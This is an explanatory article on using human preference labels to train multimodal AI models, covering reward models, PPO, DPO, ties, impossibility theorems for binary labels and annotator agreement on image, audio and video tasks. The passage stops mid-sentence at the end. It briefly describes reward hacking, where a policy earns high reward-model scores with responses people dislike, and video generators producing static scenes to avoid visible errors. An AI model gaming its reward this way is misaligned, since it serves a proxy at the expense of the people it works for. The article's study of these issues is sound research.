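# Binary preference labels and their alternatives in RLHF for multimodal models

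## How human preferences are used to train multimodal models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. A person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. This method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a natural-looking video.

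Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces modern RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between segments of play. Laboratories applied the method to language models from 2019 on, and OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT made it widely known in 2022. It has since spread to image and video generation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, MovieGen, HunyuanVideo, StepVideo, Cosmos and Wan among the large models whose developers added RLHF or a similar method after the main training.

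People still usually give feedback as binary preference labels, judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better without saying by how much or why. In *Align Anything* (December 2024), Ji, Zhou and colleagues at Peking University asked whether such labels are enough for multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one of text, images, audio and video. They called the effectiveness of binary preferences across all these modalities "an unexplored area".

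### From two responses to a trained model

RLHF needs a model that can already follow instructions. Developers usually get one by taking a model trained on a large amount of raw data and training it further on example prompts with good answers. The resulting model is called the policy, and later steps change it.

1. The policy produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make up a preference pair.
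2. Developers train a reward model on these pairs. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward.
3. The policy produces fresh responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores.

For InstructGPT, as Lambert reports, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts in the second step and 31,000 in the third.

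The second step has a gap in it. The reward model must put out numbers, and the annotators supplied only picks. The Bradley–Terry model, a much older statistical model of comparisons, fills the gap with an assumption about how scores turn into choices:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. $P$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when the reward for $y_c$ is 1 point higher, and 95% when it is 3 points higher. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would not change it.

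Training the reward model then means finding the scores that make the observed picks as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it. If the reward model puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, that pair adds 0.13 to the sum behind the average; if it puts the chosen response 2 points behind, the pair adds 2.13. An annotator's easy pick and an agonised one enter this formula in exactly the same way.

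In the third step the developers look for a policy that earns high rewards without wandering far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The average now runs over prompts $x$ and over responses $y$ that the policy itself produces. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy responds to $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. A policy optimized too heavily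 against it can end up producing responses that score highly but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this step. It treats a response as a sequence of actions, which in a language model are tokens (words or parts of words). Once the reward model has scored the whole response, PPO estimates how much better the outcome of each action was than expected, and makes the better-than-expected actions more likely. A clipping rule limits how much the policy can gain from changing an action's probability in a single update. PPO is resource-intensive because, besides the policy, the reference model and the reward model, it needs a fourth model to estimate the expected score. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't need the fourth model. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt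 and compares each score with the group's average.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The trick is that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solved for the reward, this says that $r(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for $y$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

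$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters; the other symbols keep their meanings. This loss differs from the reward model's loss only in that $h_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, replaces the reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy becomes twice as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response and half as likely to produce the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

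Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight. The training update is larger for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, but its size does not depend on how strongly the annotator felt. Lambert also cites several comparisons, mostly on text, in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO. DPO remains popular because it is much simpler to run.

Some teams use both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO). The report on *Avatar V* (2026), a system that makes videos of a person from reference footage, describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, complemented by DPO on preference pairs from human annotators.

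### What changes with images, sound and video

Ji and colleagues call both PPO and DPO modality-agnostic. In principle, the prompt $x$ in these formulas can be a photograph with a question, and the response $y$ can be a piece of music. The practical differences depend on the task.

In understanding tasks, a model takes in an image, a video or a recording and produces text. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a current example, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video, including more than ten hours of sound, and answers in text or speech. When the answer is text, the training methods are almost the same as for language models, but the annotator's job is different. Annotators comparing two descriptions of a video have to watch it, or they may prefer a fluent description of things that never happened.

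Generation tasks go the other way, from a text prompt to an image, a sound or a video. The survey *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text-to-video from image-to-video, which animates a still picture, and video-to-video, which edits existing footage. Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps to produce a video. DPO needs the probability that a model produces a particular finished video. Computing this is infeasible for diffusion models, so developers use a surrogate calculated from the individual denoising steps. The less common video models that work token by token, like a language model, can use PPO and DPO unchanged.

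In reinforcement learning for video, the reward usually covers the whole clip, but training has to adjust a long series of denoising steps. A single score gives little information about which step caused a flicker. Li and colleagues give this as one reason PPO-style RLHF is still relatively uncommon for video.

Any-to-any models combine both kinds of task. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, describes a model that uses text, audio and vision as both inputs and outputs in one interleaved sequence. A response can therefore combine modalities, such as a paragraph with an illustration, and a single label has to cover the whole response. Ji and colleagues gathered preferences for eight task types: text to text, image, video and audio; text with an image, a video or a recording to text; and text with an image to text with an image.

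### One pair of videos and what people can record about it

In a hypothetical example, a model generates two videos for the prompt "a dog catches a red ball, then drops it in a bucket". Video A shows both actions but flickers, while Video B is smooth but omits the drop. On the 0-to-3 scale used by Ji and colleagues, A might score 3 for actions and 1 for smoothness, and B might score 1 for actions and 2 for smoothness. This trade-off also occurs in practice. Li and colleagues observe that after their main training, video generators often produce static scenes and very small movements, because less motion means fewer visible errors.

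The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) sorts feedback into ordinal (which response is better), cardinal (how good each one is) and linguistic (what to say about it), and notes that the same forms extend to images and video. An annotator who leans towards video A might leave any of these records:

| Form of feedback | What it records about the pair |
|---|---|
| Binary preference label | A is better. |
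| Ranking | A, then B, then C (a third video, in which the dog never moves). |
| Graded comparison | A is slightly better. |
| Overall score, 0 to 3 | A: 2. B: 1. |
| Dimension scores, 0 to 3 | A: actions 3, smoothness 1. B: actions 1, smoothness 2. |
| Marks on faulty parts | A: flicker from second 2 to second 4. B: no drop at the end. |
| Written comment | A: "Both actions are there; steady the picture." B: "Smooth, but add the drop." |
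| Stated criteria | Catches the ball: A yes, B yes. Drops it in the bucket: A yes, B no. No flicker: A no, B yes. |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A: up. B: down. |

A ranking of $m$ videos contains $m(m-1)/2$ binary labels, so ranking two videos gives one label and ranking ten gives 45. Annotators of text can also correct the response themselves, which takes minutes for a paragraph but is seldom practical for a video.

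The first and last rows of the table are both binary and easy to confuse. A binary preference label is relative. The annotator has to choose between A and B even if both are poor, so the label doesn't show whether the chosen response is good. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response by itself. A strict viewer can reject both of two videos and a lenient one can approve both, and neither result shows which video is better. Chat products often collect thumbs ratings because they need only one response on the screen, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can train a policy on these ratings directly, without pairs. Image generators tend to collect relative judgements instead. Lambert describes how Midjourney and most of its competitors show several images for each prompt and train on the one the user selects.

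### Three places where a signal can be binary

"Binary" may describe the question the annotator answers, the data used to train the reward model, or the signal that trains the policy. A judgement can change form between these stages, so a pipeline can be binary at one stage and graded at the next.

Standard RLHF uses binary labels only in its first two steps. Annotators pick the better of two responses, and a reward model learns from these pairs. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, which can take any value. DPO on human labels has no reward model, so the policy trains directly on the binary labels.

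In early work at Anthropic, annotators compared two responses on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Lambert reports that the team kept only which response was better when training the reward model, so the training labels were binary even though the annotation scale was graded.

In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), annotators watched one video at a time and marked it pass or fail on a specific quality, such as physical plausibility. The team then treated every passing video as better than every failing one, even across different prompts, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the resulting pairs. They also paired passing videos with each other as ties, to keep the reward model from giving a few of them very high scores that a policy could exploit.

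Scores can also be converted into pairs. VideoDPO (Li et al.) uses an automatic scoring function to rate several videos per prompt on visual quality and how well they match the text. It turns the scores into winner-loser pairs for DPO, then gives more weight to pairs with a wider score gap, which recovers some of the information lost in the conversion.

| Pipeline | Who judges, and how | What the reward model learns from | What the policy trains on |
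|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Annotator, binary label | Preference pairs | A number |
| DPO on human labels | Annotator, binary label | No reward model | Preference pairs |
| Early Anthropic work | Annotator, eight-point comparison | Preference pairs | A number |
| Lian and colleagues | Annotator, pass or fail on one video | Pairs across prompts, with ties | A number |
| VideoDPO | Automatic scoring function | No reward model trained on labels | Preference pairs, weighted by score gap |

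Annotators can also give reasons along with a binary label. *VA-Judger* (2026) used such reasons to filter AI-written training data for a reward model that judges videos with sound. The team had 9,146 pairs in which the two clips were of similar quality. It used human annotators because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched the human choice only 60% of the time in a pilot on 200 such pairs. The annotators picked a clip from each pair and ticked the qualities that supported their choice. Gemini then wrote full assessments with a score for each quality, and the team kept an assessment only if it agreed with the human pick and gave the preferred clip a strictly higher score on every ticked quality. This left 4,436 training examples.

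Whether binary labels are enough is therefore a separate question for annotation, reward model training and policy training, and the remedies differ in cost. If an annotator only picked a winner, no later step can recover that person's reason, so a team that wants reasons has to pay for new annotation. If annotators gave grades but the reward model's loss ignored them, the team can still use those grades by retraining with a different loss. The policy can receive a graded signal even when all the labels were binary. For example, a reward model might score video A 1.4 and video B 0.9 although its annotators only picked winners. How much that 0.5 difference means depends on what can be inferred from many binary labels.

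## What a better-or-worse label can and cannot convey

In the example of the two dog videos, video A scored 3 for actions and 1 for smoothness, and video B scored 1 and 2. Suppose an annotator's overall judgement is a weighted sum of these scores, with weight $w_a$ on actions and $w_s$ on smoothness. Preferring A then means

$$3w_a + w_s > w_a + 2w_s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w_s < 2w_a$$

The label "A is better" therefore shows only that the annotator gives smoothness less than twice as much weight as actions. If the two weights add up to 1, the weight on smoothness could be anything from 0 up to two thirds. An annotator who ignores smoothness gives the same label as one who cares somewhat more about it than about actions.

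A different pair can narrow the range. Say video D scores 2 for actions and 1 for smoothness, video E scores 1 and 3, and the annotator picks E. The weight on smoothness must then be above one third.

Every label gives one inequality, $w\cdot(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) > 0$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $s$ the list of scores, and at best it rules out half of the weights that were still possible. With two qualities, only one ratio is unknown, so ten well-chosen labels from a perfectly consistent annotator could narrow it to about a thousandth of its range. With six qualities, there are five unknown ratios, and the same precision takes at least roughly fifty labels. Real reward models aren't given the scores, so they must also infer from the pairs which qualities the annotators were weighing.

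A reward model's abilities can depend on which pairs it is trained on. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small reward models to prefer a web caption for an image over a copy with one fact changed, such as a red fence turned blue. One model was trained on pairs where CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, could detect the change, and another on pairs where it couldn't. The two scored about the same on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. A script made all the pairs, so inconsistent annotators can't explain the gap.

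### A trade-off that no number of pairs can settle

Enough varied pairs would eventually determine the weights if the same weights applied to every prompt. But some prompts matter more than others. If quality matters a hundred times as much on one prompt, the factor of 100 multiplies both sides of every inequality for that prompt and cancels, so the labels don't change.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turned this observation into an impossibility theorem. No algorithm that learns only from better-or-worse labels can always select the model that its developer would most prefer. The proof takes four steps:

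1. Take two models, M and N, that differ on only two prompts. M responds better to one prompt and N to the other, and the algorithm has to choose between them.
2. Imagine two developers, P and Q, who agree on the better response to every prompt. P cares more about the prompt where M is better, and so prefers M overall. Q cares more about the other prompt and prefers N.
3. The labels record only which response to a prompt is better. P and Q agree on that, so they produce identical datasets, however large.
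4. Given identical data, the algorithm selects the same model for both. If it selects M it fails Q, and if it selects N it fails P.

The disagreement between P and Q is only a device for the proof. In practice there is one developer, and the algorithm cannot determine from the labels whether that developer resembles P or Q.

Whitfill and Slocum's own illustration sets a dangerous medical error against better style on two other prompts. A multimodal version might look like this, with invented numbers for how much each improvement is worth:

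| Prompt | Which model is better | Worth to P | Worth to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a medicine label: "What is the dose?" | M reads 5 mg correctly; N reads 50 mg | 100 | 1 |
| Photo of a harbour: "Write a caption" | N, slightly nicer wording | 0.2 | 1 |
| Photo of a cake: "Write a caption" | N, slightly nicer wording | 0.2 | 1 |
| Overall | | M ahead by 99.6 | N ahead by 1 |

The dataset contains one win for M and two for N in both cases. An algorithm that counts wins picks N, which suits Q but is a terrible choice for P.

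The theorem applies only when there is a real trade-off. If training could produce a model that reads the medicine label correctly and also writes the nicer captions, both developers would want it, and binary labels would be enough to find it. To look for trade-offs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run on a text model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that training worsened performance on some prompts to improve it on others, though a higher loss doesn't prove that a user would see a worse response. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no algorithm can always succeed, but not how often an ordinary one fails. As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response, which is a kind of graded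 feedback.

### When mistakes reveal the size of a difference

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They proved that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. If so, binary labels would also reveal the sizes of differences, including the large one on the medicine label.

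Their result rests on assumptions about why annotators disagree. Every response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator perceives each response's reward with some personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every prompt and every pair of responses. Under these assumptions, the reward gap can be calculated from the share of annotators who pick a response. A 60% share corresponds to a gap of 0.4 points, 90% to 2.2 and 99% to 4.6.

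A practical difficulty is that annotators usually compare each response only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of anonymous language models, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A reward model is trained on only about half as many comparisons as there are responses. To address this, the proof assumes that the reward varies smoothly with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Comparisons between similar responses can then substitute for repeated votes on the same pair.

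Both results are correct because they are based on different assumptions about the annotators. In Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, the annotator always picks the better response, so the label is the same whether the difference is small or large. In Sun and colleagues' model, annotators make more mistakes when the difference is smaller, so how often they make mistakes indicates its size. A panel of flawless annotators would therefore tell a developer less about the size of a difference than a fallible panel would.

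The disagreement is therefore about whether the frequency of a choice measures what the developer cares about. Whitfill and Slocum test this with two pairs of responses. The first pair is identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one response. The second pairs accurate health information with dangerously wrong advice. People would reject the misspelled response and the dangerous advice nearly every time. If they reject each 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same score gap of 4.6 points.

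Now suppose M's two captions are worse because each has a spelling mistake. The estimated rewards put M ahead by 4.6 on the medicine label and behind by 4.6 on each caption, so N wins overall by 4.6. This happens even though every preference label is correct and the shares are measured perfectly, because the shares reflect how reliably people notice a difference and agree on it, not how much harm it does.

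The gap between two responses is also hard to measure precisely when votes are nearly unanimous. Out of 100 votes, 98 for one response imply a gap of 3.9 points, 99 imply 4.6, and 100 imply no finite gap. The same problem appears in Sun and colleagues' proof, which divides the bound on the reward error by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is close to the probability of the choice. This multiplies the bound by 4 at $p=0.5$ and by about 100 at $p=0.99$. They therefore assume that such lopsided pairs are rare and advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

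Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap can be measured in small steps. If an accurate answer beats a vague one 90% of the time, and the vague one beats a dangerous one 90% of the time, the two gaps add up to 4.4 points without any near-unanimous vote. A longer chain of intermediate answers could show an even larger gap. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) found that links of this kind matter for accuracy. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several text datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Pairs from SHP, which connected well to the test comparisons, gave 78% accuracy. Pairs from HH-RLHF, which connected poorly, gave 74%, even though that reward model put larger gaps between responses. However, accuracy here means ordering the responses correctly, not measuring the gaps between them.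 A chain also measures each step by how easily people tell two answers apart, so it doesn't settle how to weigh a dosing error against a spelling mistake.

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 training set-ups, but their experiments can't settle the question either. They used existing reward models as annotators and generated the mistakes from a logistic formula. This is a good way to compare training methods, but it builds in the assumption that Whitfill and Slocum dispute.

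### Harmless shifts and harmful scales

The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so a reward model could mistakenly add 50 points to the reward for every response to the medicine prompt without changing any predicted choice. Preference pairs therefore cannot reveal such a shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes a proof that the shift may even differ from prompt to prompt.

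Training the policy doesn't require knowing the shift either. A shift of $b(x)$ for each prompt $x$ changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average of $b(x)$ over all prompts, so the best policy stays the same. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average score removes the shift, and in DPO the shift cancels like the $Z(x)$ term.

A wrong scale is different. If the reward model inflates caption rewards a thousandfold, P's two gains of 0.2 become gains of 200, and N overtakes M by 300 points. Whitfill and Slocum give the exact condition. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ rank all possible models in the same order only if

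$$r_2(x,y) = c\,r_1(x,y) + b(x), \qquad c > 0$$

The shift $b(x)$ may vary by prompt, but the factor $c$ must be the same for every prompt. A common factor does little harm, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model, and developers tune $\beta$ anyway.

Unknown shifts do cause problems when developers treat a reward as an absolute score. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. A rule such as "discard every video that scores below 0.8" could throw out the best available response to one prompt and keep a poor response to another.

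How much the scale matters also depends on what the reward is for. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often needs only to put responses in the right order. That is true when a system generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Squaring the scores, if they are all positive, would not change the winner. Training a policy takes more than the right order, because one set of parameters has to serve every prompt. Scale can also matter within one prompt when the outcome is uncertain. In an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), one action usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic, and another is reliably mediocre. Knowing only the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to choose between the actions.

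Can the labels at least fix the scale? The Bradley–Terry model manages it only by assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, dropped that assumption and gave each response its own spread, $s$, as well as a mean reward, $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

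Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the logistic function, converts a reward gap into a probability. A gap of 1 with a combined spread of 1 gives an 84% preference, as does a gap of 10 with a combined spread of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards and all spreads by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. Since the two responses in a pair share a prompt, the probabilities also stay unchanged when the factor differs between prompts, and this inconsistent scaling is the kind of error that misleads the policy.

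Fang and colleagues propose adding two coarse judgements of single responses, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds for these judgements are 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, then its reward must have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. They tested this on text, with other reward models or AI judges supplying the threshold labels. The method puts different prompts on a common scale only if "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing for all of them.

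### What repeated votes and ties add

If five annotators label the same pair, a developer can keep the share of votes instead of the majority's choice. Under majority voting, a 3–2 split and a 5–0 sweep become the same label. With a vote share $v$ and a reward gap $z$, the loss for the pair is

$$-\big[v\log\sigma(z) + (1-v)\log(1-\sigma(z))\big]$$

which is smallest at $z = \log(v/(1-v))$. Three votes out of five call for a gap of 0.4, and four out of five for 1.4. A single label sets $v$ to 1, and then the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only the other training data and limits on the reward model stop it from growing forever.

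Vote shares are therefore worth keeping, but a split vote has more than one possible explanation. Annotators may split because they want different things. Suppose six viewers out of ten prefer video A by 1 point each, and the other four prefer video B by 5 points each. Bradley–Terry converts A's 60% vote share into a score lead of about 0.4, although B is better for the average viewer by 1.4 points. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry training on such mixed groups behaves like a Borda count, an election rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, regardless of the margin.

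Annotators may also split because they missed something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice, $\log(p/(1-p))$, as

$$d + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference an annotator would find after considering everything relevant, $a$ is the attention that this particular comparison receives, and $d$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. With no default, a small difference of 0.2 seen with full attention ($a=1$) gives a 55% preference. A large difference of 4 seen with very little attention ($a=0.05$) also gives 55%. Xing calls the former comparison "hard because close" and the latter "hard because hidden".

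More votes can establish that the share is 55%, but they can't distinguish between these two explanations. Even to identify the better response in such a pair with at most a 5% risk of error, a panel needs at least 81 votes by Xing's bound. Halving the attention roughly quadruples that number.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Take three videos, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. X's advantages are subtle, so it wins only 60% of the votes against each of the others. Y's advantage over Z is obvious, so it wins 88% of the votes against Z. The majority prefers the better video in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks Y first, because Y's large margin over Z gives it the most votes overall.

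Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores can reproduce the true choice probabilities, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest match that scores can produce, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. In their simulations of such preferences, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the Bradley–Terry assumption held, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

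Real votes show a little of this inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Using scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters can alone create circular patterns, so the result doesn't prove that inattention was the cause.

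Allowing annotators to call a tie gives them a way to record that a difference is small. In the original dataset behind Xing's analysis, which had 57,477 votes, users chose a tie 31% of the time. Developers who force a choice turn many of these judgements into near-random labels. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two older statistical models that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model, a response has to lead by some margin $\alpha$ before its chance of an outright win reaches 50%:

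$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta r - \alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta r - \alpha)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is A's reward minus B's, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha = 1$, two equally good responses tie 46% of the time. If A's reward is 3 points higher, they tie 10% of the time. A tie therefore suggests a smaller reward gap than a clear choice does.

Good data for testing this is scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but without a human-annotated preference dataset that contained them. A tie label also doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, or whether the annotator overlooked a difference. It doesn't help with the spelling slip and the dangerous advice either, since annotators wouldn't call either pair a tie.

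### What images, sound and video make worse

These theorems hold for prompts and responses in any medium, but apart from Li, Fan and colleagues' work on images, the experiments above used text or simulated data. Still, there are good reasons to expect larger problems with multimodal models.

Multimodal responses have more qualities to trade off than text responses. Two videos with sound can differ in what happens, how things move, how sharp the picture is, how they sound and whether the sound matches the picture. Each extra quality adds an unknown weight, but each label still provides only one inequality.

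The scale problem gets worse when one model handles many kinds of task, like the eight that Ji and colleagues covered. If 70% of annotators prefer one piece of music to another and 70% prefer one reading of a chart to another, the two votes imply equal reward gaps only if annotators are equally noisy on both tasks. If taste in music varies more than chart reading does, equal vote shares correspond to unequal reward gaps, and the policy makes the wrong trade-offs between the two tasks.

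Important differences are also easier to miss. An annotator may have to replay a clip to catch a half-second flicker, or enlarge a photo to read one digit. In Xing's terms, attention is low where the evidence is small or brief. If most annotators never zoom in on a medicine label, "5 mg" and "50 mg" look like equally fluent answers. The vote could then split almost evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers nearly equal scores despite the tenfold dosing error.

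## How far annotators agree on images, audio and video

Ji and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other less often on images, audio and video than on text when building align-anything-200k, a dataset of about 200,000 preference annotations. Agreement may fall because some annotators miss details such as a brief flicker or a misread digit. Ji and colleagues concluded that binary labels alone don't capture preferences well across modalities, and added written comments to the dataset.

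### How the team annotated align-anything-200k

The team took prompts from 24 existing datasets, reworked them with AI models to suit each medium, and collected responses from 27 models for the eight task types. People then judged the responses together with AI models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for text and images and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for video and audio.

The judges scored each response from 0 to 3 on several qualities and gave reasons for the scores. Three qualities apply to every task: prompt adherence (doing what the prompt asks), rule conformity (respecting logic and the laws of nature) and information richness (depth and detail). The others depend on what the model produces:

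| Output | Additional qualities |
|---|---|
| Text | Clarity |
| Image | Aesthetics |
| Text with an image | Clarity, aesthetics, consistency between text and image |
| Audio | Aesthetics, audio consistency (smooth transitions, steady tone and rhythm) |
| Video | Aesthetics, temporal consistency, content coherence, motion naturalness |

A text answer therefore gets four scores and a generated video gets seven. In the dog video example, flicker would lower the temporal consistency score, and leaving out the drop would lower the prompt adherence score.

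In the last step, language feedback, a person or an AI model decided what the comment should cover, critiqued the response's strengths and weaknesses, and suggested refinements. Ji and colleagues later used these comments for training, and report that the comments also made annotators' preferences more consistent.

### Agreement with and without language feedback

To measure consistency, Ji and colleagues sampled 100 pairs from each task type and had 10 annotators compare the responses. They report these agreement rates:

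| Task | Without language feedback (%) | With language feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 74.1 ± 1.2 |
| Text and image to text | 62.5 ± 7.3 | 70.5 ± 3.4 |
| Text to image | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 69.2 ± 2.2 |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7 ± 7.7 | 68.3 ± 2.1 |
| Text and video to text | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 67.2 ± 1.8 |
| Text to video | 60.8 ± 4.6 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |
| Text and audio to text | 61.8 ± 6.9 | 68.6 ± 2.4 |
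| Text to audio | 58.7 ± 5.8 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |

Without language feedback, agreement on every multimodal task was at least 10 points lower than on text. The ranking of the seven multimodal tasks is less certain, because their rates differ by at most 4.5 points and the spread of each rate is wider than that. Language feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points on the multimodal tasks but by only 0.9 points on text. It also narrowed the spread on every task.

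It isn't entirely clear whose agreement these figures measure. Ji and colleagues label them "human preference agreement", but their appendix describes a comparison between human and AI preferences of the same size, with 100 pairs per task and 10 annotators.

### What disagreement costs

Suppose that the figures do compare people, that one response in each pair is truly better, and that every annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

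$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad 2a - 1 = (2q-1)^2$$

By this formula, 73.2% agreement means that each annotator is right 84% of the time, and 58.7% means 71%.

If each correct pick counts as +1 and each wrong pick as −1, the expected value of a label is $2q-1$, and the random error in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping that error the same size relative to the expected value takes a number of labels proportional to $1/(2q-1)^2$, which equals $1/(2a-1)$. For text, $2a-1$ is 0.464, and for text to audio it is 0.174, so text to audio needs about 2.7 times as many labels as text. With language feedback, text to audio needs about 1.6 times as many labels as text without feedback.

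Counting majority votes directly gives a similar answer. To pick the worse response less than 5% of the time, a panel needs 5 annotators for text, 15 for text-to-audio, and 9 for text-to-audio with language feedback.

These multipliers are rough. Text to audio would need 8 times as many labels as text if agreement is 52.9%, the low end of its reported spread, and 1.6 times as many if it is 64.5%, the high end. The multipliers would also change if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

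One assumption is that annotators are equally accurate on every pair. Agreement would also be 58.7% if 17% of the pairs had an obvious winner and annotators chose at random on the rest. Extra votes would then not help, because a single vote is enough for an obvious pair and votes on the other pairs carry no information.

If the figures compare people with an AI model, the formula becomes

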